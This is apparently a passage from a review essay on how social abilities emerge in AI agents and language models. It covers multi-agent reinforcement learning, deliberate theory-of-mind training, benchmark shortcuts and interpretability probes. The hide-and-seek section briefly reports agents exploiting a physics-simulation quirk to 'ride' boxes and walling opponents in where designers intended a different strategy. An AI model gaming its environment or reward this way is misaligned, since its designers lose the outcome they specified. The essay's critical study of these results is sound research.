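| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the forts and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
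| Later still | Hiders lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. Riding a box works because a quirk in the simulation lets an agent push itself along while holding the box beneath it, and the box moves with it.

The hiders also appeared to share the work. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues see this as division of labour, but two hiders who ignored each other would also lock more boxes than one. A simpler version of the game gives better evidence, because one hider fetched the ramp while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate.

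The designers supplied much of the setup, including actions for grabbing and locking objects and locks that opened only for the team that had closed them. Agents received the position and speed of everything in view, along with each player's team, so they did not have to work out from raw images that other agents existed. During training, a second network that estimated future rewards received information about the whole arena. When Baker and colleagues limited that network to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never progressed beyond using ramps.

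The stages also depended on the walls. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared even in games of one against one, so the sequence required an opponent but no teammates. Without walls, teams of varying size reached four stages, and agents playing one against one reached only two. Baker and colleagues also replaced the hide-and-seek reward with one for reaching unfamiliar states. Agents trained this way moved boxes most when the reward was based only on the boxes' positions, and much less when it was based on everything the agents could observe.

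The hiders learned to build forts because forts kept them out of sight. This makes fort-building a by-product of the reward, so it counts as emerged. (Biologists would call it an adaptation and reserve "by-product" for side effects that selection did not favour.) But a reward always leaves open how the agent earns it, so by this rule almost anything a rewarded agent learns could count as emerged. It helps to ask how much of the ability was already in the reward. Staying out of sight was rewarded directly, and helping teammates nearly was, because they shared a score, but no part of the reward concerned ramps.

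When hiders lock the ramps before the seekers can move, they could be anticipating what their opponents will do, or they could be following a fixed habit learned over millions of lost games. After Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than the comparison agents on three. On the tasks that involved moving objects, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. The skills were therefore probably quite specific to the game.

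### Learning from experts

In hide-and-seek, agents learned from their own successes and failures. Getting agents to learn by watching others is harder. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, put novices in a small grid world with two skilled agents. Each agent had to visit three identical tiles repeatedly in a hidden order. It earned 1 point for the first tile it visited, whichever it was, and for each later tile in the right order, and lost 1.5 points for a wrong tile. Agents turned from red to blue as they scored, and back to red after a mistake, so their colour showed how well they were doing. They earned no points for teaching or copying as such.

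After the first tile, a novice that guesses between the other two has an equal chance of gaining 1 point or losing 1.5, so it loses 0.25 points on average. Until it learns to use the result of its guess, it is better off stopping. With standard reinforcement learning, every novice stopped after the first tile, even with experts in view.

Ndousse and colleagues explain why watching did not help. The standard method changes the weights in proportion to

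Σ *R*ₜ ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the agent gave to the action it took at step *t*, ∇ gives the changes to the weights that would raise this probability fastest, and *R*ₜ is the reward that followed. If a novice sees an expert open a door but scores nothing itself, every *R*ₜ is zero and so is the whole sum. The novice learns nothing from what it saw.

To solve this, they also trained the novices to predict the next image they would see. Prediction errors change the weights even when the score is zero, and an agent can't predict the next image well without anticipating the experts' movements. Most of the novices trained this way eventually scored higher than the experts. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed it.

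| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No experts, but still the prediction task | Every agent stopped after the first tile |
| Experts, but no prediction task | Every agent stopped after the first tile |
| Reproducing the current image instead of predicting the next | Agents learned from the experts, but less well |
| No penalty for a wrong tile | Agents explored for themselves and did not come to rely on the experts |

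The third result is informative because an agent can reproduce the current image without anticipating what anyone will do. Much of the extra task's benefit may therefore have come from learning to interpret the images, and only some from modelling the experts.

The novices had learned more than a route, because they could also follow unfamiliar experts in new environments. Ndousse and colleagues moved them, without further training, to a four-tile world with six possible orders instead of two, and to a maze with a hidden goal. In both, the novices did better than agents trained alone or trained to imitate recorded experts. In the maze, the method still beat the alternatives when two randomly moving agents accompanied the experts. However, novices that always had experts around gradually got worse at doing the original task alone. Training them alone in three-quarters of the later games prevented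 this.

The ability to learn from others was again a by-product, since the reward depended only on tiles and the extra task treated other agents like any other part of the image. Nor does this ability imply theory of mind. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), simulated learners benefited from an expert by using simple social cues, without trying to infer its goals. What they learned also helped them when conditions changed.

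### Raising artificial animals

The reward in hide-and-seek depended on other agents, and Ndousse and colleagues built a world where agents did better by watching others. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University studies agents whose reward has no connection with anyone else. These agents learn from camera images in virtual copies of the places where experimenters raise young animals, and their main reward is for curiosity. In one common version, a network predicts how the encoded image will change after each action, and the reward is the size of its error. Wood and colleagues reasoned that companions are usually the least predictable things in a young animal's surroundings, so a curious agent should learn to keep them in view.

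In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) raised ten chick-like agents together, with curiosity as the only reward and a small penalty for moving. They measured grouping with an index that is about 1 when agents are scattered at random and close to 0 when they huddle. The trained agents scored 0.22 in a plain white room. In a grassy enclosure with natural scenery, agents raised together scored 0.40, while agents raised alone scored 1.19 when they met. Reducing the strength of the curiosity reward from 0.1 to 0.01 eliminated grouping. In this set-up, grouping therefore required both the curiosity reward and being raised with companions.

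McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, made a closer comparison with animals. They raised 20 artificial fish in a copy of a tank from a zebrafish study, and compared 20 checkpoints of the artificial fish with 20 days of data from the real ones. The zebrafish study had described grouping with a simple rule. If a fish has *N*₁ companions on one side and *N*₂ on the other, the probability that it turns towards the first side is

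*p* × *N*₁ / (*N*₁ + *N*₂) + (1 − *p*) / 2,

where *p* is the share of time it spends responding to others. In the real fish, *p* rose from 0.01 at six days old to 0.54 in adults. An adult with two companions on its left and one on its right would therefore turn left with a probability of 0.54 × 2/3 + 0.46/2, or 59%. McGraw and colleagues tried four kinds of curiosity reward, and with each of them the artificial fish reached a *p* at least as high as that of adult zebrafish. The match was not perfect. With nobody on the other side, real fish were as likely to turn towards one companion as towards three, while artificial fish preferred three.

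The artificial fish also came to prefer their own kind. McGraw and colleagues raised orange and blue fish in separate groups, then let each fish choose between an orange shoal and a blue one. Most spent nearly all their time near the familiar colour, whereas zebrafish in a similar experiment spent about 62% of their time there. An earlier version of the study, *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023), reported an average of 85.9%, with five of the eight artificial fish above 90% and the other three between 55% and 63%. Fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and cutting the curiosity reward from 1.0 to 0.001 weakened the preference.

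The fish preferred familiar companions, although curiosity should have drawn them towards the unfamiliar colour. They did so because the experimenters stopped all learning before the test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that agents that kept learning would continue to seek out whatever they could not predict. They justify stopping it on the grounds that many animals form attachments in an early period, after which learning slows or stops. That is reasonable, but the experimenters still supplied an essential part of the attachment by stopping the learning.

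Grouping is the clearest by-product among the abilities in these experiments, because nothing in the reward referred to other agents. It is less certain that grouping is much of a social ability. Lee and colleagues also raised agents alone with an object that moved at random, and the agents later preferred that object to ones of a different colour or shape, as newly hatched chicks do when they imprint. The agents were apparently attracted to anything that moved unpredictably, so their grouping is not evidence that they could tell another agent from a moving object.

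The resemblance to animals also has limits. According to *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), only some curiosity-driven machines imprinted when raised in the same surroundings as chicks, and 5% of the machines learned to recognise an object from new angles, compared with 87% of the chicks. McGraw and colleagues conclude only that curiosity and reinforcement learning are enough to produce fish-like social behaviour. Other learning rules might produce it too, and zebrafish may well use one of them.

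### Cooperation from working out the other player

Cooperation between selfish agents is a harder test, because each agent seems to earn more by not cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which both players get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. A player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Cooperating can earn more when the game is repeated, but agents that learn separately usually end up defecting.

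Earlier researchers got around this by building in some awareness of the other player's learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour. In one, such agents surprised researchers by rediscovering tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. Weis and colleagues wanted to know whether cooperation would appear without this built-in awareness. Their agents had also read nothing about the game, unlike the language models in the naming game.

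Each agent played games of 100 rounds and tried to maximise its own score. In half the games it faced another learning agent. In the other half it faced a randomly chosen fixed strategy, defined by five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Agents could tell which kind of opponent they had only from its moves. Across ten runs from different starting points, learning agents came to cooperate with one another.

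Weis and colleagues then made two changes, one at a time. In one version, they told the agents at the start of each game who the opponent was, including a fixed opponent's exact strategy. In the other, they removed the opponents with fixed strategies. Both versions ended in mutual defection.

To explain this, they trained agents in stages:

1. An agent that played only against fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during the game and switch to the best response.
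2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means cooperating just enough to make the other player's cooperation worthwhile while taking a larger share. Suppose the other player always cooperates and the extorter cooperates in three rounds out of four. The extorter averages 1.25 points and its victim 0.5, which is still better than the 0 from mutual defection.
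3. They made two extorters play each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and further training strengthened the cooperation.

An agent can be extorted only if it adapts to its opponent. In the full experiment, the agent had to adapt because it did not know who its opponent was. When it was told, it no longer needed to adapt, and this removed the pressure that led to cooperation.

The experiment used two learning methods, which support different conclusions about the ability's origin. Agents trained with the researchers' own method learned to predict the whole course of a game, including the other player's moves, starting with 200,000 games between random strategies. Predicting the other player was therefore part of their training objective. Agents trained with a standard method had no such task and still learned to cooperate in the full experiment, so they worked out the opponent's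 strategy as a by-product of pursuing their own score. The standard method was less stable. When two extorters trained with it played each other, some pairs cooperated at first and then went back to defecting.

Cooperation itself is both a by-product and a result of interaction, since an agent's reward favoured it only because of how the other player responded. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) also found that identifying opponents hindered cooperation, in a different set-up where agents could choose their partners. It explained that a cooperator had to learn to deal with many individuals, while a defector could profit from learning to exploit just one. Information about other agents can therefore make a social ability less likely to develop, which would be hard to guess from the reward alone.

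### Is a well-chosen environment training by other means?

A sceptic could argue that these researchers trained the abilities in by choosing the environment rather than the reward. Ndousse and colleagues openly designed their grid to encourage social learning. The argument is strongest when researchers keep adjusting an environment until the ability appears, because they are then searching for an environment that produces it, even if the agents' training does not target it.

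How much of this happened varies between studies. McGraw and colleagues used existing curiosity methods and did not fit their artificial fish to the behaviour of real ones. In each experiment, Weis and colleagues tried several training settings for their standard method and kept the best-performing one. Designers don't always get the behaviour they want. In a variant of hide-and-seek in which the hiders had to protect food, Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build large forts around it. The hiders instead pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in.

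Researchers can change an environment one feature at a time and measure the effect, which they can rarely do with the training text of a large language model. An environment that makes an ability useful doesn't specify that ability, so the ability still counts as emerged. But a claim of emergence should state the conditions under which the ability appeared. Ndousse and colleagues' work, for example, doesn't show that reinforcement learners naturally learn from experts, because theirs did so only when exploring alone was penalized and they were also trained on an extra task.

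Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tested the same method in a world built for other purposes, a game like Minecraft where agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. They measured how much an agent gained from seeing an expert, as a fraction of the expert's own score. With the prediction task, the result was −0.010, give or take 0.080, so the expert made no detectable difference. They conclude that social learning needs better methods. However, agents that could not see the expert already averaged 15.44 achievements per game, against the expert's 15.84, so even matching the expert would have raised the measure to only about 0.025, well within the margin of error. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the method fails outside its original setting, and no evidence that it works there.

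In the same game, four agents that learned together without an expert used crafting tables built by others more than 90% of the time, compared with about 75% if they had chosen tables at random. Ye and colleagues describe this as implicit cooperation, but an agent earns a point only for the first table it places, so it has little reason to build another. It can use the nearest table without registering that another agent built it.

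## Training the ability on purpose, for comparison

Outsiders can rarely find out how a commercial model came to track beliefs, but they can compare the model with others whose training is known. Several teams have deliberately trained language models on theory-of-mind questions. If the resulting abilities fail in characteristic ways, investigators could look for the same failures in a model whose training is unknown.

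### Rewarding right answers

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model reasoned in writing before each answer, and earned 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for the required layout. The questions came from three sets, with 900 from each:

- Hi-ToM has template stories in which characters move objects and leave rooms. Its questions nest up to four beliefs, as in "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks the tangerine is?"
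- FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss what the others said.
- ExploreToM has stories that a search program picked because language models got them wrong.

Sarangi and Salam trained seven copies of the model, one for each combination of these sets. They kept two tests out of training: OpenToM, a set of longer stories, and a test that required the model to list everyone in a FANToM conversation who knew a fact or could answer a question. The table shows the percentage of right answers for four of the copies. Bold marks a copy's score on a set it had trained on.

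| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, answering directly | 40.6 | 20.5 | 60.5 | 55.3 | 29.6 |
| Nothing, reasoning first | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | **82.9** | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | **91.5** | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | **85.1** | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | **81.2** | **92.0** | **81.1** | 59.4 | 41.8 |

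Transfer is the change in score on a test the copy did not train on. The trained copies reason before answering, so they should be compared with the untrained model when it also reasons first. By that comparison, training on ExploreToM raised the ExploreToM score by 27.6 points, the OpenToM score by 0.8 and the list score by 0.2. Compared with the untrained model answering directly, the same copy would seem to have gained 13.6 points on the lists, but nearly all of that gain comes from reasoning first.

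All seven copies scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM. With 600 questions, chance could move a score by about four points either way, so none clearly improved on 59.2%. A real gain of two or three points could also have gone unnoticed. With longer training, scores on the trained sets kept rising, while scores on the other sets stayed flat or fell.

### Doing best on the hardest questions

The Hi-ToM results suggest more specifically what the copies had learned. The untrained model got 66% of the questions about one person's belief right, but only 34% of those with four nested beliefs. The copy trained on one, two and three nested beliefs did better on four (94%) than on single beliefs (73%), even though it had never trained on four. Another copy, trained only on four nested beliefs, fell to 35% on single ones.

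*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely explanation. In Hi-ToM, a model can nearly always answer correctly by naming the place where the object was when the outermost character (Ann, in the example) left, ignoring everyone else in the question. This rule gets 99% of the questions with three or four nested beliefs right.

They looked for shortcuts by asking a language model to suggest some, then trying each one on questions the model had not seen. They flagged a test if a shortcut beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, or if superficial features such as the length of an option gave the answer away. Four of the eight tests they checked had such flaws, including all three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets. Sarangi and Salam's results may therefore reflect the effects of training on flawed questions more than those of deliberate training in general.

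### High scores with little reasoning

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, got more encouraging results with the same family of models. They trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions in the style of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. They trained one version of each model with rewards and another to imitate correct answers that included no reasoning. On ToMi, a test kept out of training, the standard 7B model's score rose from 55% to 74% with rewards and to 81% with imitation. The smallest model's score rose from 29% to 54% with rewards and to 78% with imitation.

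After training with rewards, the larger models wrote reasoning that tracked who had seen what. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer wrote much less than before. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score rose from 41% to 79%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse".

That description fits the 3B model less well. Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini the questions with four nested beliefs and gave it each model's reasoning minus the final sentence. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77% with a 7B model's reasoning and to 56% with the 3B model's. The 3B model's short answers evidently still contained useful steps.

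The two studies disagree mostly about what counts as a new test. ToMi, like Hi-ToM, consists of template stories about moved objects, and Zhong and colleagues flagged it for shortcuts too. Sarangi and Salam also saw large gains on questions that closely resembled the training set. Lu and colleagues did not use OpenToM, where Sarangi and Salam found no transfer.

Imitation also reduced the models' scores on school mathematics problems almost to zero, while reward training left them unchanged. A drop like this could be a sign of narrow training, but a commercial developer would probably avoid it by mixing in other training material.

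### Deliberate training that carries over

Training on better questions can produce gains that extend to other tests. Zhong and colleagues used rewards to train a 7B model on OpenToM, which had passed their check for shortcuts. The model's score rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a test based on conversations, and from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM. The ToMATO gain is smaller but is better evidence, because ExploreToM had failed the check. Training the model to imitate the same OpenToM answers instead lowered its ToMATO score to 56.8%.

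Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, got broader transfer from only 700 questions, which experts had written to defeat shortcuts. They rewarded right answers and reasoning that kept to the evidence in the story, followed set stages and stayed concise. Their 8B model improved on all six tests from outside its training data. Its score rose from 62% to 97% on SimpleToM, which asks models to apply what a character knows when predicting or judging behaviour, and from 55% to 71% on Hi-ToM. Its score barely changed on a test of everyday social common sense. A version rewarded only for right answers and format reached 94% on SimpleToM, so most of that gain didn't depend on rewarding the reasoning.

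The content of the training stories also matters. *Explore Theory of Mind*, the source of the ExploreToM stories, had found that a model needed a high share of stories requiring theory of mind. Such stories are uncommon unless someone selects for them. When the researchers generated simple stories at random, at least 78% gave all the characters the same beliefs about everything the questions covered, so a model could answer by tracking the facts. Fine-tuning an 8B model on 79,700 selected examples raised its score from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 75% to 81% on BigToM, another set of short belief stories. ToMi closely resembles the training data, since ExploreToM includes all the kinds of action found in ToMi.

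*ZenGen* (2026) describes the most elaborate attempt, which produced a family of models. The developers tested a model, grouped its mistakes by ability, and had stronger models write new items aimed at each weakness. They tried the items with the story or the question removed, and repaired those the model could still answer. Training covered beliefs, knowledge and intentions first, then emotions and social norms. Each stage combined imitation of written reasoning with reward-based training.

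| Test | 8B model before | 8B model after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 66.3% | 78.1% |
| ToMBench (varied theory-of-mind tasks) | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 54.5% | 70.1% |
| FANToM | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| SoMBench (the developers' own test) | 49.2% | 52.5% |

The 27B version averaged 79.8% across the five tests, slightly above GPT-5.5's 78.4%. But some of the training questions followed the formats and reasoning demands of existing tests without reusing their items, so the improvements are evidence of transfer to new questions and only weak evidence of transfer to new kinds of problem. The improvements were also uneven, with the 32B model's negotiation score falling from 64.4% to 62.4% during the second stage.

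### Does transfer reveal where an ability came from?

An ability that was trained in can transfer broadly, and one that emerged can work only on familiar tests. So breadth of transfer is not a reliable way to tell the two apart, although Sarangi and Salam's results suggest it is.

Abilities from pretraining can be narrow. OLMo 2 13B became sensitive to characters' knowledge during pretraining, yet the word "thinks" was enough to make it fail most stories in which the character had watched the move. Larger models can be brittle too. *Explore Theory of Mind* reports accuracies as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B on some story categories, and Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 fell from 88% on an easier test to 59% on their hard questions. These results are weaker counterexamples, because nobody outside the companies knows whether such models had targeted training, and the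 search program in *Explore Theory of Mind* chose stories to make each model fail.

An ability trained on purpose can also generalise, as it did in Wu and colleagues' model. Their 700 questions may, however, have only brought out an ability the model already had. Lu and colleagues suggest this about their own results, where fine-tuning may have activated reasoning skills from pretraining. If so, broad transfer after deliberate training would partly reflect an emerged ability. But an investigator who saw only the finished model could not work out how much had emerged and how much was trained in by measuring how far the ability transfers.

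Narrow success would still be useful evidence that an ability was trained in if trained-in abilities were narrow much more often than emerged ones. Nobody appears to have measured how often either kind is narrow.

The reversed difficulty pattern is a more useful sign. If a model whose training history is unknown does better on four nested beliefs than on one, it has probably learned a shortcut from template stories, though those stories could have been in its pretraining data. A normal pattern doesn't rule out deliberate training. After ZenGen's first stage, the 8B model scored 89%, 73%, 68% and 66% as the number of nested beliefs rose from one to four.

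### What a fair comparison would hold constant

The results of training depend on which model is trained, as well as on its size. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on simulated conversations. The assistant that wrote the example replies could see the simulated user's beliefs and goals, but the models in training could not. All three models improved on ToMi. Qwen and Llama also improved on BigToM, but OLMo 3 got worse. A difference in transfer between two unrelated models may therefore have little to do with how each acquired the ability.

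The amount of data may matter just as much. Training on ExploreToM stories lowered the Hi-ToM score by 7 points in Sarangi and Salam's study, which used 900 questions, but raised it by 29 points in *Explore Theory of Mind*, which used 79,700 examples. The studies also used different models and training methods, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference.

The format of a test can change a model's score without any training. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) asked models to write an if-then rule before answering, for example that if a café worker thinks a jug holds oat milk, they will make the latte with it. This instruction alone raised an untrained 7B model's score on OpenToM location questions from 46.5% to 62.4%. Reward training with the same instruction raised it to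 90.5%. Training therefore added about 28 points, while a comparison with the ordinary prompt would suggest 44.

In a fair experiment, researchers would pretrain two models of the same size on the same amount of text, including false-belief stories for one and similar stories without mistaken beliefs for the other. They would then choose checkpoints of the two models that scored equally on ordinary false-belief stories and give them the same unfamiliar tests, already checked for shortcuts. If the model trained on false-belief stories did worse on these tests, then poor transfer would be some evidence that an ability had been trained in deliberately. None of these studies made that comparison, and all of them started from models that a developer had already post-trained.

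## Looking inside the network

Two models can give the same right answers about John's book in different ways. One might form a record of what John believes and use it for any question about him, such as where he will look or what he means by a remark. Another might have a separate shortcut for each kind of question. Researchers can rarely tell which from test scores, but they can measure and change anything inside an open model, so they can look for the record directly.

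A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use and add to. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next word from the activations of the last token in the final layer.

### Reading beliefs with probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that fact in some form.

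Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct in an early study of this kind, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They followed the story with a statement about which milk the pitcher contains, and trained one set of probes to tell whether the statement was true and another to tell whether Noor would believe it. Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true. On Noor's belief, probes on most heads were at chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

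They then pushed the activations towards the pattern for statements that the character believes but the reader knows are false. The table shows accuracy before and after. The last column is the sum of the two accuracies minus 100%, the same measure used for OLMo 2.

| Question | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Effect of the character's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the character believe? | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 28 → 51 points |
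| What will the character do? | 92% → 88% | 30% → 41% | 22 → 29 points |
| What must the character believe, given what they did? | 91% → 61% | 22% → 44% | 13 → 5 points |

Pushing in a random direction changed little. For the first two questions, the intervention made the model more responsive to what the character knew. For the third, it mostly made the model favour false beliefs regardless of the story, so the pattern is at best a partial representation of belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that internal representations of other people's beliefs become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning, but shift when the wording changes in ways that should not matter.

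### How a model looks back through a story

A probe can detect information that the model does not use. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching on stories with two characters. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the process runs roughly as follows:

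1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. The marks for characters and containers are in place at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" carries the marks for Carla and the cup as well as its own. This ties the three together. The token "beer" does the same for Bob and the bottle.
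3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks reach the last token of the prompt by layer 34. Attention heads match these copies to the marks stored at "coffee" and bring back its order mark, "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, heads use that mark to find the second drink in the story and bring back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these matches a lookback. The best evidence for the order marks comes from a second story in which Carla acts first and pours tea. When the researchers copied the last token's activations from this story into the original after layer 56, the answer became "tea", because by then the activations encoded the word itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied activations evidently encoded "first drink", and the first drink in the original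 story was beer. A stored association between Carla and a particular drink could not have produced that answer.

Another lookback handles what the characters can see. When asked what Bob believes is in Carla's cup, the model should answer "unknown" by default. If the prompt adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model links that sentence to the question between layers 24 and 31, and Bob's beliefs then include what Carla did. Patching in those layers changed the answer only when the researchers replaced the activations at both the sentence and the question, as expected if the two have to match. The researchers are less sure what this lookback retrieves, because two characters give too few possibilities to tell.

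Having only two characters may also make the order marks look more reliable than they are, since everything in the story is either first or last. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covered nine models, found that retrieval by position works well at the beginning and end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models also use two other mechanisms. In the basic stories, no character has a false belief, though Bob may not know what is in Carla's cup.

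### Mistaken beliefs

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied mistaken beliefs using sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for small parts of a model's activity that changed its answer when replaced, and found two kinds that served different functions.

One part, called the slot, holds a colour. A slice fitted to questions about Anna's belief changed answers about reality about 90% as effectively, so the slot doesn't specify whose colour it is. The other part, the router, acts at the question and determines whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one. Router activity taken from a sentence about a different object in a different colour made the model switch between the two colours in its own story, and the model never gave the colour from the other sentence.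 Removing the belief router from OLMo 2 7B reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing the reality router hardly affected it.

The slot also served the same function whether the text stated the character's belief or the model had to infer it from which of two painters the character had seen. In base models, a slice fitted to one kind of belief controlled the other with 74% to 97% of its usual effect. This is the clearest evidence that a model reuses one representation of the believed value instead of having a separate shortcut for each kind of belief. The evidence is still narrow, because the test sentences were simple and formulaic, and the models only had to name a colour, not predict what anyone would do.

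Steele and colleagues also show that a probe can find information at a point where the model does not use it to choose an answer. A probe on the colour words could perfectly distinguish colours in the sentence about belief from colours in the sentence about reality. But the slice that controlled the answer at those words did not distinguish between them, and the model made its choice elsewhere.

### Machinery that also handles photographs and code

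The belief-tracking components that Sahin and colleagues found also respond to outdated photographs and copied variables in code, so a mechanism's reuse across tasks doesn't make it social. If `a` is a list in Python, `b = a` makes both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes when the list does. But `b = a.copy()` gives `b` its own copy, which keeps the old values when `a` changes, just as John's belief stays the same when something changes after he has left the room.

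Sahin and colleagues patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and compared the effects across tasks. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with that for photographs and at 0.90 with that for code. They then steered the relevant heads during belief stories. A direction calculated from photographs shifted the answers slightly more than one calculated from beliefs, and one calculated from code had about three-quarters of the effect. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker, with the belief direction having only 36% of the effect of the code direction.

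*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion to Steele and colleagues' study, extends their account to other situations that differ from present reality, including fiction and hypotheticals. Together these results suggest that models have a general way to keep a version of events separate from the current facts, and that they use it for beliefs among other things. People seem to differ, as Sahin and colleagues report that an area on the right side of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs or maps. Models may also have belief-specific parts that these experiments missed.

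### Finding and removing parts

Brain researchers find such areas by comparing brain activity during stories that require theory of mind with activity during similar stories that do not. In a language model, researchers can also set the selected parts to zero and measure which abilities get worse.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with understanding implied meaning. The idea is plausible because understanding what a speaker implies often requires working out what they have in mind. Across 48 models, scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its score on implied meaning better than its general language score did.

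They divided theory of mind into seven kinds of ability, concerning beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, perceptions and non-literal communication, and covered these with four sets of contrasting stories. In one set, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out running, and a control story describes a printed bus timetable that has gone out of date. For each of 20 models, they then:

1. recorded every unit (a single number in a layer's output) at the last token before the answer;
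2. tested which units responded differently to the two kinds of story;
3. kept the units with reliable differences, up to 1% of the model's total;
4. set these to zero and retested the model;
5. repeated the removal with an equal number of units that had responded least to the contrast.

Removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25 and implied-meaning scores by 0.30 on a log-odds scale. For a model that scores 70%, a loss of 0.25 is about five and a half percentage points. These losses were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from removing the control units, a difference of a little over one point. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from removing that many units, whichever they are. The control units were the least responsive ones. Removing repeated random selections instead would have shown how much damage to expect by chance.

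Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", for good reasons. Their hypothesis predicted that removing the selected units would hurt performance on implied meaning more than on general language tests, but the harm was not reliably larger. The removal also harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where, about as much as it harmed the social abilities. And it did more harm than the control only when the units were selected using stories about beliefs or economic games, not when they were selected using stories about what speakers intend, even though those stories should have been closest to implied meaning.

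Their contrast would also tend to miss the mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found. If the same heads handle both Tom's belief and an outdated timetable, they respond to both kinds of story, and the contrast cancels out their response.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, ranked individual weights by how strongly a small change to each would affect the loss on false-belief tasks, and excluded those that mattered most for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced the highest-ranked remaining weights with an average value. Changing as few as 0.001% of the weights, about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, substantially lowered theory-of-mind scores, while changing random weights did not. For each model, they varied how many weights they changed and reported the largest drop in scores, which will have made the effect look larger.

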